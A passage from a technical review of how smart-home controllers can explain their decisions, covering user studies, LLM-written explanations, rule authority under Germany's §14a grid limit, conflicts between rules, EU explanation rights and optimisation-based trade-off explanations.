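| The air conditioning is on in an absent flatmate's room | It is sunny and the windows are closed | It would be off if the door had been open for over ten minutes and a window was open | Counterfactual |
| The blinds stop halfway | Someone pressed the button twice and the plant lights are off | They would close fully if the plant lights were on | Counterfactual, narrowly |

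Five participants favoured causal answers, four favoured counterfactual ones and eight had no clear preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the wording of causal answers 4.24 on average and that of counterfactual answers 2.94. Content ratings were nearly equal, at 3.53 for causal answers and 3.65 for counterfactual ones. Individual content ratings typically varied by about a point, so a gap of 0.12 among 17 people could easily be chance. Trapp ran no statistical tests because the group was so small.

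The locked door is the clearest test of wording because both answers contain the same fact. Fifteen of the 17 participants ranked the causal answer first. They may have disliked the other answer's clumsy wording more than its type of explanation, since "the door opens at 8:30" would have told them the same thing without the double negative. Trapp suggests using a language model to improve the phrasing.

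In the scene where the music did not start, the counterfactual answer was compared with very weak alternatives. When no rule has fired, SmartEx's standard reply is that no rule was executed, and participants ranked this slightly below getting no explanation at all. A causal answer that mentioned the meeting might have done much better.

The researchers conclude that people prefer causal answers under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they can act on them. The evidence for this is weak. Everyone saw the scenes in the same order, with the three time-pressured ones first, so participants may have grown used to the counterfactual wording by the later scenes. The published paper also describes the locked-door advice as something people could act on and the air-conditioning advice as something they could not. Trapp's thesis reverses this and is surely right, because people can open a window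 but cannot make it later than 8:30.

In the lighting scene, participants strongly preferred to be told that connecting a device to the projector would give them full brightness. That answer solves a presenter's problem but omits the rule that limits the lights when only one person is in the room. A filter that favours what people can change will tend to omit rules they cannot change. If a grid operator's limit restricted the heating and the software found a way around it, the resident might never hear about the operator.

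### Explanations from each device, and before anything happens

SmartEx needs a central service that understands every rule in the home. *A generic and modular reference architecture for self-explainable smart homes* (Houze, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2022) addresses homes where devices have no common vocabulary and people add, replace and remove them while the home is running. As Herbold and colleagues describe the design, a local explanatory component monitors each part of the home and explains its behaviour in shared terms, as events and true-or-false statements. A central component called Spotlight combines these local explanations into one for the whole home.

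If a resident asked why the bedroom was cold, for instance, the heater's component might report that the heater was off because a window was open, and the window's component could then report when it opened. A manufacturer could in principle provide the component for its own device, which would help with appliances whose internal software the controller cannot inspect. Sadeghi and colleagues object that every device has to support the same interface, which is difficult because the products on sale vary so much. They also find that the design handles only simple rules for single devices, such as a thermostat that switches off above a set temperature, and not rules that involve several devices.

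ExplainTAP, from Gallo, Maenza and colleagues at Italy's National Research Council, lets people ask why a rule would or would not run before anything has gone wrong. It reads a home's rules and current state from Home Assistant, and users can also enter an imaginary situation, such as a cold day with nobody home. Its "why/why not" analysis identifies which triggers the situation satisfies, which it does not, and which readings are responsible, then presents the results as text. The software also does not have to infer which rule the person means.

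The tool also looks for rules that affect each other through the physical world. For example, one rule may open the windows when the air is bad, and another may turn on the heating when the room gets cold. Opening the windows can then cause the heating to come on. ExplainTAP can detect this because it contains a list of how devices affect temperature, light and air quality. It reports the interaction as a possibility, since the room may not get cold enough to trigger the heating.

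In *Context-dependent Explainable Daily Automations*, Gallo, Maenza and colleagues tested two ways of presenting the results with 25 students. With a visual dashboard, users selected a problem from a list and read about it in panels. With a chatbot, they could ask why something happened and then agree on a change to the rule. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the chatbot averaged 78.3 and the dashboard 47.7, a large difference even for a small group. The participants were all between 21 and 28 and had taken some programming courses, so older residents may respond differently.

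A usability score does not measure whether the chatbot's explanations were correct. In one sample from the paper, a rule has "below 18 degrees" in its name, but the chatbot's explanation has the heating turning on below 14. A resident would not know which number to believe, whether the mismatch is the model's mistake or a typing error.

### Letting a language model write the answer

Peña-Cáceres, Mestre and colleagues, in *Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems* (2025), use a language model to write the whole explanation. When the home does something on its own, a separate predictive model decides whether the resident needs an explanation. If so, it also decides how much attention the message should demand, when it should arrive, and whether it should cover what happened, why, why not, what if or how to respond. Another component fills a fixed prompt template with these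 choices, the action, the event that triggered it, any condition, log data and a user profile. The language model then writes a sentence or two from this prompt.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task. They wrote 228 household scenarios, had GPT-3.5 draft an explanation for each, and asked experts to check and correct the drafts. In one scenario, Maria, who is 65 and has little technical knowledge, comes home on a winter evening to find the heating off. She gets a message that the system detected a problem with the thermostat and that she needs to reset it by hand.

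To test the design, 30 evaluators rated explanations for ten scenarios from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Clear | Useful | Suited to the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, simple prompt | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5, full prompt | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, full prompt | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The simple prompts described only the action and gave no information about the trigger or the user, so it is not surprising that the models given them scored low for suiting the situation. The last two rows are the fairer comparison because both models had the same information, and there fine-tuning added between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

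A survey of 118 people produced more mixed results. Participants read five imaginary situations with the system's explanations and rated them on eight scales. About 66 per cent of the ratings for usefulness and 62 per cent of those for clarity were positive. For pleasantness, 40 per cent were positive and 38 per cent negative. The sample included 94 men and only 24 women, and only about 4 per cent reported low technical experience, which is the group Maria represents.

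Participants described the explanations as reliable in 56 per cent of the ratings. They had no house, log or sensor readings to compare the explanations with, so they were judging how reliable the text sounded. The fine-tuned model scored 0.92 out of 1 for consistency, but that measures whether its answers to related questions agree with each other, so a model that repeated the same false cause would also score well.

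Peña-Cáceres and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect explanations that the model has made up. It does not diagnose faults either, so its repair advice comes from general patterns that the model learned in training. In one example it tells a user to adjust the pressure valve on a sprinkler, but not all sprinklers have one. A current model would probably write better sentences than GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, but somebody would still have to check them against the trace.

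All of their test cases were simple ones. The system cannot yet explain a decision in which several rules applied at once.

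## The view that an explanation must say whose rule applied

Suppose a tenant comes home to a flat at 19 °C and learns from the explanation layer that a heating rule fired. A housemate may have added the rule last week to save money, the landlord may have taken it from the lease, or the grid operator may be using a power that a federal regulator gave it. The tenant could argue with the housemate, dispute the landlord's reading of the lease or complain to the regulator. "A heating rule fired" is true in all three cases, so it does not help the tenant choose among these responses.

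Naming the person who set up a rule may not be enough. Dana, the visitor in the office kitchen, learns from SmartEx that Bob set up the rule that muted the television. She still can't tell whether Bob was carrying out company policy or just dislikes noise, and there is little point in asking him to change the rule if it is company policy. Supporters of this view therefore want an explanation to include the authority behind a rule as well as its author.

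A drawback of naming who set a rule is that it can also reveal private matters, such as that one person in a shared flat has been turning down the heating in another's room. The person whose room it is has a good claim to know that, but a weekend guest probably doesn't. For guests, a role such as "a resident" or "the owner" may be enough.

### How rules enter a home with several rule-makers

In Hoffner and Kaufman's design, a Rule Administrator, which can be a person or mostly software, checks each rule that a resident or an outside party proposes. The rule must have the correct syntax, its author must have permission to read and change everything it mentions, and it must not contradict a rule already in force. If the rule passes, the system adds it to the home's list of rules and switches to the new list at a quiet moment.

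Software can also propose rules. For example, one component detects that Joe turns on the air conditioning whenever his room is hot and humid, and recommends a rule that does it for him. An explanation should distinguish a recommended rule from one that Joe wrote, because he may have accepted the recommendation without much thought.

The design stores each rule in a list with its author's name, but that is not where an explanation layer would most easily find the name. When a rule's conditions are met, the top layer of software, the home manager, sends the layer below a request to change the state of the home, signed with its own key. A log kept in the lower layer would therefore attribute every automatic change to the home manager. One-off commands are easier to trace, because a resident who changes the temperature from a phone presents a digital ticket that contains their user name.

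An explanation layer could look up the author in the list if the list still contained the rule that ran. Hoffner and Kaufman describe neither an archive of old lists nor a function that explains decisions. Sending the rule's identifier, version and author with each request would supply most of what is missing and looks like a small change.

Permissions can also shape a decision without any rule firing. For example, the owner can enforce the 5 °C minimum by limiting which temperatures residents may choose. If a resident asks for 4 °C, the system refuses. A list of the rules that fired would not include the refusal, so the system has to log refused requests as well.

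The electricity company and the municipality can only recommend actions, such as running the laundry at two in the morning, unless the administrator makes their rules obligatory. This works for energy-saving tips, but a legal duty applies even if the administrator hasn't marked it as obligatory.

### One institutional rule in full: the German power limit

To trace an institutional rule, an explanation layer needs a record of the rule's issuer, legal or contractual basis, version, period in force, scope, priority and any right to override it. These seven entries can require a lot of detail, as the German grid operators' power to limit heat pumps and car chargers shows.

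Section 14a of the Energy Industry Act, reproduced in gesetze.legal's *§ 14a EnWG*, allows the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, to require agreements under which grid operators control certain devices in return for lower network fees. Its *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen und steuerbaren Netzanschlüssen* (2023) gives the details.

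| Entry | The German limit |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The Bundesnetzagentur made the rule, and the local grid operator gives each order under it |
| Basis | Section 14a of the Energy Industry Act, ruling BK6-22-300, and the agreement with the customer |
| Version | Annex 1 to the ruling, 27 November 2023 |
| Period in force | Since 1 January 2024, with no end date; an order lasts only as long as the grid needs it |
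| Scope | Private car chargers, heat pumps, air conditioning and charging batteries, if the connection exceeds 4.2 kW and the device started operating after 2023 |
| Priority | Above competing commands, such as an electricity supplier's, wherever they conflict |
| Right to override | None during an order |

In October 2025, the municipal utility Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025) still named the November 2023 rulings as the ones in use. In June 2026, Diehl, Lilienkamp and colleagues (2026) wrote that regulation provides for this kind of control but that the control is coarsely designed. The Act changed in December 2025, so a record that cites only "section 14a" does not identify a version.

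The issuer entry needs two names because complaints about the rule and complaints about an order go to different places. According to VDE's *Zielbild zur Steuerung in der Niederspannung*, only the local grid operator responsible for the connection may use the section 14a power to turn down devices. An electricity supplier that turned down a heat pump to save itself money could not rely on that section.

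Whether the rule applies depends on facts about the device. A heat pump that draws less than 4.2 kW may still fall under the rule, because its backup heater counts toward the total. A heat pump installed in 2022 is exempt if its owner had no earlier control agreement and has not opted in. If the owner had an agreement with reduced fees, the old terms can continue until the end of 2028. Without the installation date, an explanation layer can't determine whether the operator had the right to limit the device.

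The reason for an order matters too. Normally the operator must identify a threat of overload from current measurements, and the ruling sets a benchmark of five minutes for acting on the result. Operators that cannot yet do this may use "preventive" control, based on planning data, for up to 24 months and no more than two hours a day. Telling a household that "the grid was overloaded" would then be false, because the operator only expected an overload. vzbv (2022), the federation of German consumer organisations, criticised an early outline of the rules for having no daily time limit. The final text has one only for preventive control.

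Customers choose in advance how they will receive orders. Under direct control, the operator sends each device its own limit, which is never below 4.2 kW. Alternatively, the home's controller receives one limit for all the devices and divides the power among them. The ruling gives a formula for the guaranteed minimum:

minimum = 4.2 kW + (number of devices − 1) × sharing factor × 4.2 kW

This version applies when no heat pump or air-conditioning system is larger than 11 kW. For two devices the sharing factor is 0.8, so a home with a heat pump and a car charger keeps at least 7.56 kW. If its controller gives 5 kW to the heat pump and 2.56 kW to the car, the grid operator set the total, but the controller's split made the car charge slowly. Telling the resident that "the grid operator limited your charger" would direct them to the wrong party. The limit also covers only power from the grid,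 so a car can charge faster if the home's own solar panels supply the extra electricity.

Grid operators must document each intervention clearly enough for an expert to follow, including the measurements behind it, its strength, its duration and the devices involved. They must keep these records for two years and show them to the regulator on request. Operators must also provide customers with notice that a reduction is under way, but customers have to make sure they can receive it. A public website lists monthly totals by postcode, but the ruling does not give customers a right to see the measurements behind a particular order.

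Since March 2025, customers have also had to keep evidence of how their device carried out each reduction, likewise for two years. Home Assistant's default of five traces per automation would not be enough.

These records can have financial consequences. If the operator followed the rules, the customer generally cannot hold it liable for damage from a reduction, except in cases of gross negligence or of injury caused by ordinary negligence. In return for accepting control, customers can choose either a discount of €110 to €190 a year or 60 per cent off the network charge per kilowatt-hour, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2023). Some operators have been slow to introduce the fee reductions, especially the one that varies by time of day. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Informationsschreiben 04/2026* (2026) reports that the regulator threatened two of them with penalties.

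### What customers in Colorado were told

On 30 August 2022, the energy company Xcel stopped about 22,000 customers in Colorado from changing their own thermostats during hot weather. According to the Denver television station KMGH, people who tried to turn up the cooling saw a message about an "energy emergency". All of them had joined a voluntary programme that gave them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year in exchange for letting Xcel adjust their thermostats on hot days.

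Customers could normally cancel these adjustments. Xcel told the station this was the first time in six years that customers could not, and blamed a power plant outage combined with the heat and heavy air conditioning use.

"Energy emergency" correctly describes the cause, a shortage, but it sounds like a government order. Xcel's authority came from an agreement that customers had accepted and could leave. A better message would have named the programme, explained that Xcel had suspended the usual override, and given the time when customers would regain control.

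### How homes settle conflicts between rules

Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, tested what happens when a conflict between rules is left unresolved. They wrote two apps for Samsung's SmartThings that reacted to the same television being turned on. One opened a window if the room was above 30 °C, and the other closed it if it was raining. On a hot, rainy day, both rules applied. In repeated runs, the window's switch sometimes only turned on, sometimes only turned off, and sometimes did both, in either order. An explanation that cited the first app's rule for an open window would be correct but incomplete, because the second app's rule applied equally and the outcome was due to chance.

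Fixed priorities remove chance from conflicts between rules. Hoffner and Kaufman arrange rule-makers in a tree with the Rule Administrator at the top, and each person's rules override those of anyone below them on the same branch. If the owner added the resident to the system, the owner's rule wins. Two people at the same level have to take their conflict to the nearest person above both of them. Argumentation systems, which treat rules as arguments for and against an action, can also rank them, but someone still has to supply the preferences.

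A single ranking tree fits institutional rules poorly. For example, a German grid operator outranks the owner on how much power the car charger may draw but has no authority over the bedroom temperature. The design also includes separate permissions for each kind of setting, which could handle this if the system checked them together with the ranking.

Negotiation makes more sense between equals. The Rule Administrator can send a conflicting rule back to its author with a warning, and the author can then talk to the other person and propose something else. If one housemate wants 19 °C and the other wants 22 °C, they might agree on 20.5 °C. The system would then store one rule under the name of whoever typed it in. Unless the system also records the agreement, the other housemate may later think the rule was imposed on them.

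SHACR, the 2026 system from Marghalani and colleagues, looks for conflicts before they cause trouble. It stores a home's rooms, devices and rules as a graph, with links for physical effects, such as a robot vacuum setting off a motion sensor. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the tests, reads the graph and looks for three kinds of conflict:

- In a logical conflict, two rules give opposite commands to one device.
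- In a semantic conflict, one rule sets off another by changing something like temperature. A heater warms a room until a window opens, which cools the room and starts the heater again.
- In a physical conflict, the connection runs through a longer chain of devices. A rule that turns off a smart plug at night may also cut the power to a security camera.

The researchers tested it on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments, where 88 of the rules were involved in a conflict.

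| Method | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | False alarms (among 115 clean rules) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with rule text only | 42 | 14 | 0.59 |
| SHACR | 70 | 20 | 0.79 |
| SHACR with seven worked examples | 79 | 0 | 0.95 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of conflicts found with the share of alarms that were correct. The first two rows use the same model, so the improvement comes from the graph. The score in the last row is probably too high. Four of the seven examples showed harmless pairs of rules like those that had caused false alarms, and Marghalani and colleagues doubt that the perfect result would hold in real homes. Without the examples, SHACR found only 16 of 31 semantic conflicts.

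These figures measure only detection. To repair each conflict, SHACR proposes a change, such as an extra condition or a new priority, and applies it only if the user approves. It then checks whether the two rules still give contradictory commands to a shared device. This is a sensible test for logical conflicts, but the plug and the camera never received contradictory commands, so a repair that left the camera without power could apparently still pass.

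SHACR's graph also has no node or link type to show who issued a rule. A resident could approve a change to the landlord's rule, or lower the priority of a grid operator's limit, without learning that they had no authority to do so.

Whatever method settles a conflict, the losing rule can appear in an explanation only if the system logs it. Home Assistant keeps a separate trace for each automation, so two rules that fight over a lamp may leave two traces of successful runs. For the losing side, a record needs:

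- the rule, its version and its issuer;
- the readings that made its conditions true;
- the action it called for;
- how the system settled the conflict, and who chose that method.

With these, a tenant could learn that the living room is at 20 °C because the landlord's limit in the lease outranks the tenant's own rule for 22 °C. If the Rule Administrator rejected the tenant's rule when it was proposed, there would be no record of the rule running, and the explanation would have to draw on the log of rejected proposals.

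### Rules that applied and rules that changed the outcome

In the worked example, the owner's 16 °C minimum ruled out none of the three temperatures, while the grid operator's limit ruled out 21 °C. But the limit changed the decision only if the controller would otherwise have chosen 21 °C.

Under the real German rule, the limit would not have affected the heating. Holding the house at 21 °C takes 2 kW on average, less than half of the guaranteed 4.2 kW. On the same evening, the 4.2 kW limit could cut the power of an 11 kW car charger by more than half. An explanation that cites the limit as the reason for the room temperature would therefore be wrong, even if it described the law accurately.

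Such an answer can also protect the person responsible. A landlord who has capped the heating at 19 °C would be happy for tenants to read that "a grid limit was in force".

Leaving out every rule that was not binding creates a different problem. Suppose a housemate has capped the temperature at 20 °C and the grid operator's limit also rules out 21 °C. Removing either rule alone changes nothing, so a program that tests them one at a time will classify both as non-binding and omit them. Each party could truthfully say that the house would have been just as cool without their rule. The explanation layer has to test the two rules together and name both.

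### What the law requires

Two EU laws give people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or consent permits such a decision, the person can contest it and ask for human involvement. For decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

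The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh the competing interests.

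An ordinary heating decision would almost certainly not qualify. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so it usually does not cover a resident who runs Home Assistant only for their own household. If a landlord or energy company operates the controller, the GDPR does apply to personal data such as who was home and when. But keeping a home at 20 °C instead of 21 °C for three hours has no legal effect and is not nearly as significant as refusing someone a contract. A system that automatically cut a tenant's heating in January over unpaid rent would be much more likely to qualify.

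Tenants do have a more general right under Article 15 to a copy of their personal data and to any available information about where it came from. They could use this right to obtain the presence readings behind a decision, but not necessarily the landlord's rule, which may contain no personal data about them.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act's original timetable, this right applies from 2 August 2026. But it depends on the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which EU lawmakers have since moved to delay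 until December 2027.

The date makes little difference to home heating, which is not on the list. Many home controllers would not count as AI under the Act anyway, because it does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The closest entry in Annex III covers safety components used in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which might include an AI system that protects a local grid from overload. Article 86 expressly excludes that entry.

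## The view that a trade-off is explained by the rejected alternatives

The statement "the controller balanced cost and comfort" is true of almost every decision an optimising controller makes. It would have been just as true at 19 °C or 21 °C, so it does not explain why the house was at 20 °C. Supporters of this view therefore want an explanation to describe the best options the controller rejected, including their cost and temperature, and to give the reason it rejected them.

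### Solving the worked example

The controller in the worked example adds the weighted discomfort to the energy cost and chooses the option with the lowest total. The totals below use a weight of €0.10 per unit of discomfort.

| Temperature held | Cost of energy | Discomfort | Discomfort × €0.10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | €2.40 | 0 units | €0.00 | €2.40 |
| 20 °C | €1.80 | 3 units | €0.30 | €2.10 |
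| 19 °C | €1.20 | 12 units | €1.20 | €2.40 |

The controller chose 20 °C, which was 30 cents better than either alternative. The grid operator's limit ruled out 21 °C, but the controller would have rejected 21 °C anyway, so the limit did not affect the choice.

The controller would choose 20 °C at any weight w between about €0.067 and €0.20, including the €0.10 used here. The upper limit comes from comparing 20 °C with 21 °C (1.80 + 3w < 2.40), and the lower limit from comparing it with 19 °C (1.80 + 3w < 1.20 + 12w). At €0.25, the controller would have chosen 21 °C if the grid operator had allowed it.

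Each extra degree costs 60 cents for the evening. Going from 19 to 20 °C removes nine units of discomfort, but going from 20 to 21 °C removes only three. Residents can check whether they agree with the controller's choice of 20 °C without thinking in these units. The choice suits anyone who would pay 60 cents for the first degree but not for the second.

A resident who asked why the house was at 20 °C might get this answer:

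> Holding 19 °C would have saved another 60 cents, but the house would have been two degrees below your preferred 21 °C instead of one. At the current setting, that difference counts as 90 cents. Holding 21 °C would have cost 60 cents more, for an improvement that counts as 30 cents.

An explanation that gave only the weight would leave out how the controller measures discomfort, which matters as much. If it counted degrees without squaring them, as the Indiana controller did, the three options would have 0, 3 and 6 units of discomfort. The controller would choose 19 °C at any weight below €0.20 and 21 °C at any weight above it, and 20 °C could at best tie.

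### Weights in published home controllers

Published controllers price comfort very differently. *Should Belgians Install an Advanced Energy Management System in Their Electrified Dwelling?* (Ruddick, Coosemans and colleagues, 2026) simulates 500 Belgian homes with electric heating, hot water and, in most cases, a car charger. One of the controllers it tests, TreeC, uses machine learning to build decision trees. TreeC's training objective adds €5 for every kelvin-hour of discomfort (one hour spent one degree outside a comfort range). At that rate, three hours at one degree too cold cost €15, fifty times as much as in the worked example.

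However, the penalty applies only after the first 30 kelvin-hours in a year. Training uses the total for the whole year, so no single evening has its own penalty. The finished tree contains tests, such as whether the outdoor temperature is below 4.8 °C, but not the weight. The argument for reading such a controller directly is a separate view.

The study's predictive controller has no comfort weight. It minimises the electricity bill while aiming to keep the temperature within the comfort range, so the question "how much is my comfort worth?" has no answer in euros. The engineers used their judgement to choose the range, which is 5 °C wide because earlier research associated that width with 10 per cent of people being dissatisfied.

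Some controllers give the grid its own weight. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EnergyBridge*, tested ways for a virtual power plant, a company that pools flexible demand from many homes, to ask households to use less electricity for an hour. One of the controllers in their comparison plans an hour ahead with these weights:

| | Energy cost | Residents' discomfort | Power above the grid target |
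|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| During a grid event | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Discomfort normally counts 1.8 times as much as the grid target, but only about 1.1 times as much during an event. If a resident asks why the house became warmer at six on a summer evening, part of the answer may be that the weights changed. The controller also rescales each quantity before weighting it, so a resident cannot tell from the number alone whether they agree with a weight of 0.45.

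During an event, this controller usually removes the cooler thermostat settings from its list before it compares the rest. A resident who wanted the house cooler would learn nothing from a comparison of the remaining options. The explanation has to include the settings the controller removed and why it removed them.

A weight is hard to interpret without the other numbers in the formula. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling controllers, notes that the ratio between the energy and comfort weights determines the compromise. Weights of 1 and 2 therefore produce the same decisions as weights of 10 and 20. The home controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) divides importance between energy and comfort with a single number from 0 to 1, but it also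 multiplies each by a scaling constant, so setting the number to 0.5 would not necessarily make them equally important. The controller also counts no discomfort between 20 and 26 °C, so it has no trade-off to explain to someone who feels cold at 20.5 °C.

### Choosing which alternatives to describe

A controller may reject thousands of plans, and most of them are not worth mentioning. In the worked example, heating to 22 °C would cost about €3.00 without improving comfort, because the controller counts only degrees below 21. Planners say that 21 °C dominates 22 °C, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The controller would reject a dominated option whatever weights it gave the objectives, so mentioning that option does not help explain the trade-off.

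Sukkerd and colleagues designed their method to find only undominated alternatives. It takes each objective in turn and solves the planning problem again with an extra condition:

minimise (weighted sum of the other objectives) + (small weight × this objective),

subject to this objective improving by at least a set amount.

Of all the plans that improve the chosen objective, the new plan is the one that does best on the other objectives. If the required improvement is too small, the new plan will be almost the same as the old one, and the user will learn nothing from it. The suggested remedy is to set a larger target and let the planner miss it at a penalty, as long as the objective still improves.

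A template puts each comparison into words: an available improvement, the plan that would have achieved it, what that plan would have made worse, and a statement that the improvement was not worth the loss. For example, the robot might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because it would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. If no plan improves an objective, the explanation is that the objective already has its best possible value.

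The wording depends on how people measure the objective. Minutes and collisions can appear as plain numbers, but a score for intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the robot reports how many locations on its route are "somewhat intrusive". Discomfort in a home has no natural unit either, so "one degree cooler than you asked for, for three hours" is easier to judge than "3 units".

In the worked example, the method would find no plan more comfortable than the chosen one, because the grid operator's limit excludes 21 °C. The explanation layer would then report that comfort was already as good as possible, without mentioning the limit. To avoid this, it would have to repeat the search with each outside rule removed.

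Residents can also name the alternative themselves. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people three plans and collected 168 questions about them. In about 90 per cent of the questions, participants asked for a particular choice to be compared with an alternative. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan rather than left out.

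Their software turns such a question into a constraint, solves the problem again and shows the two plans side by side. If a resident asked why the car was not charging before dinner, it would produce the best plan that charges the car before dinner. The resident could then add another condition and repeat the process. People may end up accepting the original plan or deciding that their own is better.

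Sometimes no plan meets the resident's request. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, works on systems that combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities, as a home does when it switches on a heater and the temperature rises. In such systems, a planner may fail to find a plan even when one exists, so Sarwar adds a mathematical check to try to prove that the request is impossible. A resident should know whether the request is impossible or the software only failed to find a plan.

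A wrong forecast can make any of these comparisons misleading. In the Belgian simulation, a car was plugged in on Saturday 18 March 2023, and the predictive controller forecast that it would stay until 12:30 on Sunday. Selling spare solar power paid better on Saturday, so the controller scheduled the sale for that day and the charging for Sunday. But the car left at 18:00 on Saturday without a full charge.

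An explanation that compared the two plans on Saturday afternoon would have been faithful, but the forecast behind it was wrong by more than 18 hours. On average, forecasts of how long a car would stay connected were off by more than seven hours. If the explanation had included the expected departure time, the driver could have corrected that time.

### An experiment with 99 people

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether descriptions of rejected alternatives help people spot a plan that does not suit them. They recruited 106 people online and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Each participant received prices to use as their own preferences, such as $1 per second of travel time. Participants saw three routes that the robot proposed on a map and decided whether each was the best for them. Half of the routes in the study were the best available at the participant's prices, and the planner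 had chosen the others using different priorities.

All 99 participants saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty also saw an explanation with one to three alternatives. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1).

The paper's discussion describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. The reported coefficients give these approximate chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

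| Robot's priorities | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

This is still a large improvement, especially when the robot's priorities were wrong for the person. Without the explanation, participants got most of those cases wrong but were about as confident as in the other cases. Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

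The experiment made one part of the task easier than it would be at home. Participants had exact prices for everything, had passed a test on using them and could use a calculator, whereas few residents know what an hour at 19 °C is worth to them.

### What multipliers reveal about limits

Rerunning a plan shows whether a limit mattered, but many optimisation programs already calculate a number that helps to answer this. This number, the limit's multiplier, measures how fast the best total would fall if someone loosened the limit slightly. In the literature it is often called a KKT multiplier, after the mathematicians Karush, Kuhn and Tucker.

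To see how this works, suppose the controller in the worked example can choose any temperature. If x is the number of degrees below 21, energy costs 2.40 − 0.60x euros and discomfort is 3x² units. With a weight of €0.10,

total = 2.40 − 0.60x + 0.30x².

The total is lowest at x = 1, which is again 20 °C. This takes 4.5 kWh, and the grid operator allows 4.8. Raising the limit to 5 kWh would change nothing, because the controller is not using all the energy it already has. The multiplier is therefore zero. The same reasoning applies to any limit with room to spare, and the general rule is

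multiplier × unused room = 0.

Suppose the operator reduces the limit to 1.3 kW, or 3.9 kWh over the evening. The house can reach only 19.6 °C, and the total rises to about €2.15. The multiplier is now €0.16 per kilowatt-hour, so another tenth of a kilowatt-hour would reduce the total by roughly one and a half cents.

Comfort has no multiplier in this example because it is a penalty, not a limit. A colder house adds to the total but breaks no rule, so there is no limit to loosen, and the weight already determines how much discomfort adds. If the residents replaced the penalty with a firm minimum of 20 °C, that minimum would have a multiplier of 60 cents per degree, the amount each degree adds to the bill.

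A multiplier can be zero even when the controller uses all the energy it is allowed. If the operator allowed exactly 4.5 kWh, the controller would use all of it, but the multiplier would still be zero because the controller would have chosen 20 °C anyway. Multipliers also describe only small changes, and they are not available in this form when a controller must choose between separate options such as on and off. The predictive controller of Ruddick and colleagues makes some such choices, so an explanation layer would have to rerun it to test a limit.

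### Hierarchical Causal Abduction, step by step

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) combines multipliers with reruns to explain model predictive control. The method needs access to the controller's objective and limits, so it does not work on a learned controller whose workings are hidden. The method also uses a hand-built map of physical effects (sunshine raises temperature, ventilation usually lowers it) and patterns that software found in about three months of past data.

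For each action, the method tests five possible reasons in a fixed order:

1. A limit required it.
2. Most similar actions would have broken a limit. The method changes the action by up to 10 per cent and checks whether more than 70 per cent of the variants fail.
3. Without the action, a limit would have been broken later.
4. It reduced costs by more than 5 per cent against a baseline.
5. More than half of the conditions that usually precede the action were present.

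The method stops at the first reason that the evidence supports. It first tests for a firm limit, keeping only multipliers above a threshold because solvers can return tiny non-zero values for limits that do not matter. It then relaxes the limit whose multiplier is largest relative to its threshold and solves the problem again. If the action changes and the new plan breaks the old limit, the method identifies that limit as the cause. Where the controller uses penalties, the method removes them one at a time and solves again after each removal.

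It then adds physical background from the map, and a language model, GPT-4o, writes the explanation. The whole process takes about a second.

One of the paper's examples is a greenhouse at 21.9 °C on a cold morning, with the heating at 70 per cent. The reason is the predicted temperature, not the current one. The forecast is for 5 °C outside and no sun, and the rerun shows that the greenhouse would fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30 without heating, compared with 20.2 °C with it. The generated explanation gives this reason, but it also wrongly calls 18 °C a hard safety limit. In the paper's description of the greenhouse, the hard limit is 14 °C, and 18 °C is the edge of the comfort range, which is a preference.

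The researchers compared their method with several others, including LIME, which makes small changes to the current inputs and observes which ones affect the output. They used an automated score from 0 to 1, called "answer correctness", to measure how closely each explanation matched a human-written reference.

| Test | Shared settings | After calibration | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated greenhouse | 0.478 | – | 0.311 |
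| Building | 0.394 | 0.894 | 0.225 |
| Chemical plant | 0.406 | 0.880 | 0.356 |

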